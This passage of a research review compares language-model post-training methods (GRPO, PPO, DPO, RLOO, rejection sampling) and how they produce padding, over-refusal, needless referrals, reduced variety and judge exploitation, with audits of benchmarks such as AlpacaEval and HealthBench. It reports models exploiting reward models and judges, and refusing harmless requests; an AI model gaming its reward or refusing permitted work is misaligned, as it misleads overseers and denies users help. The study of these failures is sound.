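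The exploits also hurt the model's performance. Training on health questions without an added bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The bonus was large and artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges cause this much harm.

### GRPO against rejection sampling

Chaudhry compared two algorithms using the same prompts and the same checker. Each problem gives a range of integers and steps for filtering and transforming them, and the answer is one number, such as the median of those that remain. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

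The training set had 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the curated set contained the 73 that the untrained model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. For rejection sampling, the untrained model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty, and at each step the model wrote eight new answers to each of eight problems. To give rejection sampling a fair chance, Chaudhry tuned its settings in 27 trial runs but used one existing recipe for GRPO.

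The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model and the last two rows, which are single runs. Accuracy is measured on 300 new problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. The last two columns use random sampling, and the last column covers 100 of the problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers cut off | Accuracy per random attempt | Solved within 64 tries |
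|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 4.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection sampling, curated | 66.9% | 3.1% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling, curated | 70.1% | 1.6% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 7.6% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 8.7% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, mixed, format-only reward | 63.7% | 1.0% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, mixed, random reward | 47.7% | 4.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

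On the curated problems, GRPO led rejection sampling by 10.9 percentage points, and by at least 10 points in each of the three pairs of runs. GRPO had sampled more answers there, 19,200 against 14,016. When both methods had sampled 19,200 answers, GRPO still led by 9.2 points on the mixed set and 8.4 points on a set of easy problems.

Repeating rejection sampling three times, with new answers from the improved model each time, recovered 3.2 points, or about 30% of the gap. The rest could come from several differences that Chaudhry did not separate. GRPO also learned from failed answers, sampled from the current policy at every step and used a larger learning rate. Rejection sampling kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated its training data. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 retained answers were to hard problems, where GRPO gained most. Limiting the number of answers per problem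 might have narrowed the gap.

GRPO's answers were longer than those from rejection sampling and more often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, although cut-off answers earned no reward in training. On the curated problems, GRPO would have led by 7.8 points even if all its cut-off answers had been wrong and all those from rejection sampling had been right. On a harder test set, the limit cut off 35% of GRPO's answers and 15% of those from rejection sampling, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from the scores there.

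The controls show which gains required a reward for correctness. The format-only control rewarded any finished answer with a clearly stated result, right or wrong. It raised the accuracy of a random attempt from 42.5% to 60.3%, but lowered accuracy in the main test. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2%, about as high as GRPO with the correctness reward. A higher benchmark score after training with a checker may therefore reflect better formatting. The random reward lowered every measure of accuracy.

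These results cover one synthetic task, one small model and at most 100 training problems. Chaudhry notes that Xiong and colleagues found rejection sampling competitive with GRPO when they sampled new answers at every iteration, using a pool of about 860,000 problems. In the new experiment, answers sampled once from the starting model were not enough, but this does not show that GRPO is generally better.

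### Sharpening or new ability?

GRPO made the model much more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve within 64 tries. This fits the view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly teaches a model to do regularly what it could previously do only occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts already has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Raising its success rate to 80% greatly improves the single-try score but barely changes the 64-try score.

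But the test could hardly have revealed a new ability, because the starting model already solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 tries. A fair test would need problems that the starting model fails even after many tries.

Whether a method counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. A method that the model uses once in 10,000 answers has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 64 tries, so a test of that size would probably miss it. A training run that samples a million answers to suitable problems would produce it about 100 times and could reinforce it. Longer runs did this with a rare move in the puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

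## Do the methods fail differently when trained on the same data?

GRPO beat rejection sampling when Chaudhry trained a small model on puzzles with checkable answers. But padding, needless refusals and similar failures matter most on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. Researchers can test whether the algorithm contributes to these failures only if every method starts from the same model and uses the same prompts and judgements. Few experiments do this, and most of those measure overall quality instead of particular failures.

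### Six methods on LLaMA-7B

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, made the broadest comparison. They started from a LLaMA-7B model after SFT on general instructions and trained it on about 20,000 preference examples, roughly half of them about safety. PPO and best-of-16 used a reward model trained on these examples, while DPO and two related methods, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), used the examples directly. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a pair of answers. ORPO has no reference model and adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

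A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives results on requests from sources outside the training data. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor contain harmful requests, and AlpacaEval contains ordinary ones. The last column shows how often the model's reply to a harmful request was at least as good as the reference at explaining consequences and offering alternatives.

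| Method | Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails | Harmful requests answered, DataAdvisor | Ordinary requests refused | At least as concise as the reference | Useful alternatives, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.1% | 91.3% | 1.4% | 48.7% | 9.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 45.3% | 73.9% | 1.5% | 33.5% | 20.2% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 56.1% | 46.1% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 25.6% | 63.2% |
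| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.9% | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 1.7% | 44.1% | 22.7% |

The methods differed much less on harmful requests from the same source as the training data. The SFT model answered 20% of these, and the other five models each answered between 1.5% and 8.5%. A developer who tested only on these requests would have missed most of ORPO's weakness.

The SFT model had seen no safety data, so the gap between it and the others reflects their extra data as well as the methods. The remaining five rows are a fairer comparison. Best-of-16 and PPO used the same reward model, yet best-of-16 answered more than twice as many harmful requests on BeaverTails. Best-of-16 can only choose among the SFT model's answers, whereas PPO changes the model.

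False refusals were rare under every method, but they were measured on AlpacaEval, whose requests, unlike XSTest's, don't resemble dangerous ones. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

After training on the same preferences, DPO gave less concise answers than the SFT model, while PPO gave slightly more concise ones. DPO's loss can itself favour long answers, but the extra length seems to have been useful here, since DPO also offered the most alternatives when it refused. Janiak and colleagues think PPO struck the best balance between conciseness and offering alternatives. An earlier PPO model trained on the same general instructions, but without safety data, had become wordier. They suggest the safety examples made the difference, which fits Singhal's finding that a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons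 scored shorter answers higher.

The conciseness scores are the least reliable. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 98% of labels for whether a model had answered a harmful request, but on only 63% of labels for conciseness, where random guessing would often produce about 50% agreement.

### Settings and starting models

PPO's low rate of false refusals depended on its KL penalty. Janiak and colleagues explain in an appendix that they tuned the penalty coefficient β to 0.4 to keep the KL divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that value. With a much smaller β, the same algorithm and data might have produced a seriously over-cautious model. They published no curve, so the size of the rise in false refusals is unknown.

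Even at the chosen setting, PPO refused more ordinary requests than any other method, about 42 of AlpacaEval's 805 compared with 18 for DPO. When the model sampled its answers with less randomness, PPO's refusal rate fell from 5.2% to 0.9%. The researchers did not match the methods for KL divergence, so some of the differences may come from how far each method moved the model. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

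The ranking also changed with the starting model. On LLaMA-7B, the DPO model answered fewer of BeaverTails' harmful requests than the KTO model (11% versus 29%), but on Qwen2 it answered more (42% versus 17%). The Qwen2 check did not include PPO or best-of-16, so it is unknown whether PPO would have kept its advantage.

### RLOO against PPO, DPO and rejection sampling

The main comparisons of RLOO with other methods date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those in the datasets. In the runs below, RLOO and rejection sampling drew four answers per prompt.

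| Method | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) | Mean tokens, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61 |
| Rejection sampling | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 17 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104 |

Training with DPO again produced the longest answers. Answers after PPO training averaged only 17 tokens, although Singhal's PPO runs had lengthened answers on other data. Answers that short suggest this run went wrong, so its 32% win rate is poor evidence against PPO in general.

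RLOO's lead over rejection sampling was small with four answers per prompt and larger with two. It also coped better with errors in the reward. When the researchers added random noise to the scores, the reward from rejection sampling fell far more than RLOO's. Suppose two answers differ by $d$ points in true score, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. Rejection sampling picks the better answer with probability

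$$P(\text{better answer chosen})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=1$ and $s=3$, this is 59%, so in the other 41% of cases the model imitates the worse answer. RLOO's advantages are still +1 and −1 on average, because the noise averages out. This protection covers only random errors, not a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers.

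Rejection sampling was also harder to keep close to the reference model. At β = 0.25 and above, it moved further away than RLOO did and earned less reward. The KL penalty can influence which answer rejection sampling selects, but it doesn't weaken the training on that answer.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) compared RLOO with DPO on Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages. The same reward model labelled the pairs for DPO and scored the new answers for RLOO. After training on 50,000 prompts in five languages, the RLOO model beat the starting model in 54.4% of comparisons and lost in 35.8%, while the DPO model won 43.8% and lost 39.1%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

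The difference between DPO and RLOO may come more from the answers used in training than from the loss functions. Each DPO pair contained answers from two outside models, and in every language except English, one of the two was a machine translation. The translated answer was rejected 91% of the time, so a model trained with DPO could learn much of the preference by avoiding text that sounds translated. RLOO instead used scores for answers that the model itself generated during training.

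RLOO's lead shrank to 3.2 points when Dang and colleagues used all 23 languages and 230,000 prompts. That RLOO run deteriorated after half a pass through the data, and the reported figure comes from its best checkpoint. They suspect over-optimisation. They had set β to 0.01 for RLOO and 0.5 for DPO, which made it much easier for RLOO to exploit the reward model.

### GRPO on open-ended chat

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of using fresh answers from the effect of the loss function. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 real user prompts and used one reward model to score all the answers. For DPO, they paired the best- and worst-scoring answers. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model had generated before training. In other runs, they replaced the model generating the answers with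 the current model every ten updates, every five updates or at every update.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o judged the answers for the first two columns. The last column comes from separate runs on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. On AlpacaEval, refreshing the answers at every update raised DPO's score by about 22 points, while replacing DPO with GRPO lowered the score by 5. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o ranked GRPO above fully refreshed DPO, but an older GPT-4 judge ranked them the other way round. The two losses therefore performed about equally well once both had fresh answers.

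They also shared a failure in the chat runs with fresh answers, where lengths generally grew during training as the model exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. The researchers chose their final checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, which kept the worst of this out of the results. Their GRPO did not divide by answer length or by the standard deviation, so those terms cannot have caused its growth in length. Without them, GRPO is close to RLOO, so the result probably applies to RLOO too.

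Training on chat prompts alone with fully refreshed DPO lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mix of chat prompts and checkable mathematics problems raised it to 57.3% and still improved the chat scores. The algorithm was the same in both runs, so the loss came from the choice of training tasks.

### When the data or reward matters more

In *TherapyGym*, a study of therapy chatbots, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) also compared GRPO with other methods on open-ended dialogue. They trained Qwen3-4B in conversations with simulated patients. A language model scored each conversation for therapeutic skill and subtracted a small penalty for each of four safety failures, such as overlooking a crisis. GRPO earned a higher skill score than SFT or DPO in a matched test.

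Whether GRPO made the chatbot safer depended on a safety penalty in the reward. The judge found safety failures at an average rate of 38% before training, 13% after GRPO with the penalty, and 43% after GRPO without it. Clinicians who rated 20 conversations per model, without knowing which model had produced them, confirmed an improvement with the penalty, from 38% to 20%.

Other failures persist under every method because the training data barely address them. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied DPO, ORPO and RLOO to Llama 3 8B using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They gave the model text in African American English or Standard American English and measured how likely it was to describe the writer with various adjectives and occupations. The starting model linked African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable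 traits, and none of the methods changed this pattern much. Nearly every model also linked African American English with less prestigious jobs when the texts in the two dialects differed in content. The result was the same for RLOO, even though it used an existing public reward model trained on other data.

In 2024, researchers varied each part of preference training separately. Better preference data improved the models most, followed by the choice of algorithm, a better reward model and additional training prompts. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Those margins are much smaller than the 22 points DPO gained on AlpacaEval from fresh answers, although the tests differ.

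### Loss of variety

Trained assistants also give less varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. This hurts users who want several ideas for a story or several views on a contested question. It also weakens methods such as best-of-N, which depend on differences between samples.

Some loss follows from the objective that all the methods share. Suppose the reference model gives four different answers 25% each, and their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives them 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, although the answers are almost equally good. Researchers use several measures of what is left:

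- Semantic distance converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs.
- Lexical variety counts distinct sequences of words, with an adjustment for how many one would expect by chance.
- Logical variety uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict one another.
- The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers. In the example, it would fall from 4 to about 2.6 if the answers had nothing in common.

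The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. On story prompts, the final reasoning model used more varied words than the pretrained model (lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories were more alike in meaning (semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Word counts can also make short answers look more varied than they are. In Ahmadian's dialogue test, PPO had the most distinct word pairs for its length, but its answers were so short that they had little room for repetition.

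Olmo 3's reasoning and direct-answer models went through the same sequence of training methods but with different data. The table shows how semantic distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's value and averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
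| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more variety from the direct-answer model than from the reasoning model, probably because SFT on two teachers' worked solutions had already left the reasoning model with little. The reinforcement-learning stage, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, changed variety little on average, but it removed 37 points from the direct-answer model on school mathematics. These figures are not a basis for ranking the algorithms, because the data and starting point changed along with the stage, but they show that the same algorithm can have very different effects.

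Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers alone. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the loss remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all their variety on stories, but a judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. The judge preferred the other trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

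The differences between methods look modest when the training data is the same. Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced semantic variety relative to SFT, but their results for PPO are mixed. Its outputs were slightly more varied than SFT's on two of four test sets and less varied on the other two. DPO's outputs were a little less varied on all four. KTO had the largest drop, from 0.288 to 0.195 on AlpacaEval.

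Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply in mathematics training under both GRPO and refreshed DPO, but fell less in chat training. They suggest that a reward model's graded scores may preserve more variety than a reward that is only 1 or 0.

### Which failures appear under which method?

The table combines these comparisons with evidence on each failure from single-method experiments. Evidence is strong if several experiments agree, moderate if it comes from one controlled experiment or a few with mixed results, and weak if it comes from a single figure or run. Most of the evidence on rejection sampling comes from best-of-N. Empty cells mark what has not been tested.

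| Failure | Rejection sampling or best-of-N | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Less concise than SFT (weak) | Longer or shorter, depending on the reward and settings (strong) | Shorter than DPO's (weak) | Longer with a learned reward (strong) | Usually longer (strong) |
| Refusing harmless requests | No clear change (weak) | More at high KL divergence (weak) | | Common with a safety-only reward (weak) | More or fewer, depending on the model and test (moderate) |
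| Needless referral | | | | | |
| Agreeing with mistaken users | More or less, depending on the reward (moderate) | More than after SFT in one model (weak) | | Slightly more under some scoring rules (moderate) | |
| Worse answers despite a higher measured reward | Yes (strong) | Yes (strong) | Suspected in one run (weak) | Yes (strong) | Similar decline as KL divergence grows (strong) |
| Less varied answers | | Mixed (weak) | | Small or large loss, depending on the task and starting model (moderate) | Some loss, depending on the data (moderate) |

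## How do evaluations reward or hide these failures?

Most comparisons of training methods rely on a judge to pick the better of two answers, and a model can win more often by acquiring one of these failures. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 23%. Training can have a similar effect. In Li's experiments, standard GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's unadjusted chat score but lowered its length-adjusted score.

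A model can also look safer by refusing more. One that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any safety test that contains only harmful requests.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 general instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

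Judges' preference for long answers may be partly justified. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does depend on length. In its experiments, length influenced judges through the amount of information.

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

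$$P(\text{tested model wins})=\sigma\left(a+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+c\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $a$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers. The difference in length is divided by its standard deviation $s$, and φ measures how much this scaled difference affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a moderately long one. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

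Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, but only 41% when the lengths are equal. Ignoring differences in difficulty, the log-odds of winning are 0.41 in the first case and −0.36 in the second. The gap is about tanh(1), or 0.76, so the length coefficient φ is about 1. If the model always wrote answers that much longer, its raw win rate would be 60% and its corrected rate 41%, so it would seem better than the baseline despite being worse at equal length. In practice, the regression can estimate φ because the difference in length varies across instructions.

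Before the correction, a Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO and run with best-of-16 had a win rate of 34.9% on the leaderboard, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

### What the correction leaves open to gaming

A developer can exploit the correction by making bad answers short. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a weak penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which was still more than three times the raw rate.

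Changes in length also affect the score even when they aren't meant to game it. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate was 42% when it was asked to be concise and 52% when it was asked to be detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama 3 8B model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length instruction. A developer could therefore gain several points by finding the length that scores best.

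*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a length limit in each prompt, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it on 49% of prompts. Stating a limit removes the reward for writing too much, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose a sensible length when the user sets no limit.

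The regression corrects only for length. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add other features, such as the presence of lists. Bold text would be easy to add, but flattery and unjustified confidence would be much harder because researchers would first need a reliable way to measure them. The correction also applies to padding and useful detail alike, so a model whose answers are longer because they are more informative loses some of the credit it deserves.

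### Llama 4 Maverick and Olmo 3

Dubois and colleagues checked their correction by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on public votes. With the correction, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although an improvement of this size could be chance (p = 0.07). The votes used as the standard also have biases, including the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.

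In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. Meta released a different version for download. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena's early analysis found that style and tone had been important, but Meta didn't publish all the differences between the two versions, so the 30-place drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

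The Allen Institute for AI had to choose between two Olmo 3 checkpoints, one with better chat scores and one with better reasoning scores. It chose the one that reasoned better, but a developer who looked only at chat scores would have released the other. Lanchantin's chat-only training run made the model worse at mathematics, a decline that a chat score can miss. But reasoning tests don't measure whether an answer is clear or suits the user, so they can't replace chat evaluations.

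### An audit of both safety errors

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) measured refusals of harmless prompts and harmful compliance with toxic ones in the same models. The paper says it tested 21 open-weight models, but its results list 22. It used OR-Bench, XSTest and two test sets about demographic groups, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has about 125,000 toxic and 125,000 benign statements, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia.

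A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage of harmless prompts refused and the second is the percentage of toxic prompts answered unsafely. BOLD contains no toxic prompts.

| Model | OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest | BOLD, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 / 13.79 | 1.32 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 2.00 | 0.06 |
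| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13 / 15.69 | 0.64 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 6.44 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17 / 0.00 | 2.58 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 / 29.71 | 0.93 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 12.44 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 / 4.36 | 1.99 / 0.05 | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32 / 0.00 | 3.43 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38 / 1.76 | 1.38 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.07 |
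| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 / 0.16 | 3.32 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85 / 4.30 | 3.24 / 0.02 | 2.44 / 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Silma-9B | 2.51 / 15.35 | 5.89 / 2.75 | 2.22 / 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91 / 0.33 | 2.67 / 0.02 | 3.11 / 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jais-7B | 3.07 / 14.86 | 31.44 / 2.38 | 4.89 / 3.56 | 1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67 / 0.46 | 8.61 / 0.11 | 3.78 / 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62 / 8.95 | 32.28 / 0.72 | 11.11 / 1.33 | 1.91 |
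| Baichuan2-7B | 5.63 / 13.46 | 23.12 / 0.15 | 4.89 / 2.00 | 4.56 |
| Rakuten-7B | 7.58 / 2.34 | 13.06 / 0.57 | 5.78 / 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88 / 0.00 | 5.47 / 0.00 | 4.89 / 0.00 | 2.34 |
| Bllossom-8B | 7.96 / 0.90 | 14.59 / 0.05 | 2.00 / 0.00 | 3.45 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 / 0.00 | 7.97 / 0.01 | 8.89 / 0.00 | 2.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38 / 0.00 | 6.62 / 0.03 | 9.78 / 0.00 | 8.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 / 0.30 | 17.08 / 0.05 | 4.22 / 0.00 | 2.80 |
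| Airavata-7B | 40.70 / 11.70 | 50.04 / 4.22 | 1.56 / 8.67 | 0.62 |

Some models had low rates of both errors. The 32B and 72B versions of Qwen-2.5 gave no unsafe answers on OR-Bench and refused well under 1% of its harmless prompts. Between Qwen-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful compliance on OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.16% while refusals stayed level. Refusals on XSTest fell from 2.44% to 0.44%. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-32B made both errors less often than DeepSeek-R1-7B.

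Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.03) and conclude that they are independent. That result depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both. Without it, the correlation between the OR-Bench rates is about −0.38, so the remaining models that refused less tended to give more unsafe answers. This trade-off is much weaker than the one Cui and colleagues reported in 2024, and the Qwen models show that a developer can avoid it.

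The audit attributes the differences between model families mainly to post-training. Its statistical test of this is inconclusive because it covers only a few generations, but one comparison in the table supports this explanation. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B come from the same pretrained model, yet the first gave unsafe answers to 15.69% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and the second to none. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than other groups. Airavata's results fit this claim, but DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of the toxic prompts about mental disability and 0.59% of those about Jewish people.

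Results varied with the test set and the judge. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench but under 2% on XSTest. A second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, closely matched the first on refusals (r = 0.99) but not on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). Its harmful compliance rate for Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen was 1.12%, ten times the first judge's figure. One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements and reported agreeing with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. Both counts can't be right, because the two judges gave different labels in every case. The refusal rates are therefore much more reliable than the harmful compliance rates.

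### Two models with the same safety score

Falcon3-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B both gave unsafe answers to 0.00% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A safety report with only this figure would make them look equally safe. But of the 80,359 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Falcon3 refused 9.47% and Qwen refused 0.17%, so Falcon3 was about 56 times as likely to refuse a harmless request of this kind.

Reporting only refusals of harmless prompts would be just as misleading. DeepSeek-R1-32B refused 0.13% of them, slightly fewer than Qwen, so it would seem the better model despite its many unsafe answers.

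Even the shared score of zero is imprecise, because OR-Bench has only 655 toxic prompts. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one such prompt in 250 would still have about a 7% chance of scoring zero.

### How health tests score referrals

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations and criteria written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. An answer's score is the share of available points it earns, as with rubric rewards in training, but criteria for things an answer should avoid carry negative points.

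Under a physician-written rubric, an answer loses points for omitting a referral if a criterion asks for one, but it loses points for a needless referral only if a physician thought to include a penalty. Suppose the rubric for a question about a mild cold gives 10 points for saying how long colds last, 5 for listing the symptoms that would justify a visit, and −5 for sending the user to a doctor anyway. An answer that earns both positive scores but adds a needless referral gets 10 out of 15, or 67%. Without the penalty, it gets 100%, the same as if it had left the referral out.

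OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists "appropriate escalation" among the qualities that physicians' rubrics assess in HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. This should cover both missed and unnecessary referrals, but an overall score combines them with accuracy, completeness and much else. A developer who wants to know whether training caused over-referral needs separate results for cases that call for a professional and cases that don't. Averages can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

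Long answers have an advantage under rubrics because they can meet more criteria, so OpenAI also publishes length-adjusted scores. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page lists a preview of GPT-5.6, whose answers averaged 1,764 characters, with a raw score of 55.6 and an adjusted score of 57.0. The adjustment can therefore raise the score of a model that writes relatively short answers. It will do little to discourage needless referrals, since a referral takes only a sentence.

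Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open implementation of the test, uses GPT-4o-mini as its default judge. In Mahmoud's medical training runs, a policy learned to earn credit from GPT-4o-mini that three stronger judges rejected. Someone who trains a model against GPT-4o-mini and then tests with it could mistake exploitation of the judge for better medical advice.

### When leaving out a disclaimer counts as a failure

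In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 real questions that people had asked chatbots and developed criteria for judging the answers. Under one criterion, overreliance prevention, an answer fails if it gives personal, high-stakes guidance with no disclaimer or referral. This explicitly includes emotional guidance that doesn't direct the user to support. An answer passes if it explains a general concept without applying it to the user's situation.

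The criterion also says that an answer should have no unwarranted disclaimer, but the list of reasons to fail an answer doesn't include unnecessary disclaimers. A model could therefore reduce its failure rate by adding a referral to every answer. The table shows how often models failed this criterion without web search. Analytical questions call for judgement or advice.

| Model | Factual questions | Analytical questions |
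|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 30.4% |

These rates don't show how often a user was at risk. The published examples of failures include an answer about retirement planning in general and one about whether a betting limit would reduce gambling in the United States. Neither question asked for personal advice. The two human annotators initially agreed only moderately on this criterion, with a kappa of 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Discussion raised the kappa to 0.80. The researchers tried two judge models, which matched the human labels on this criterion 74% and 80% of the time.

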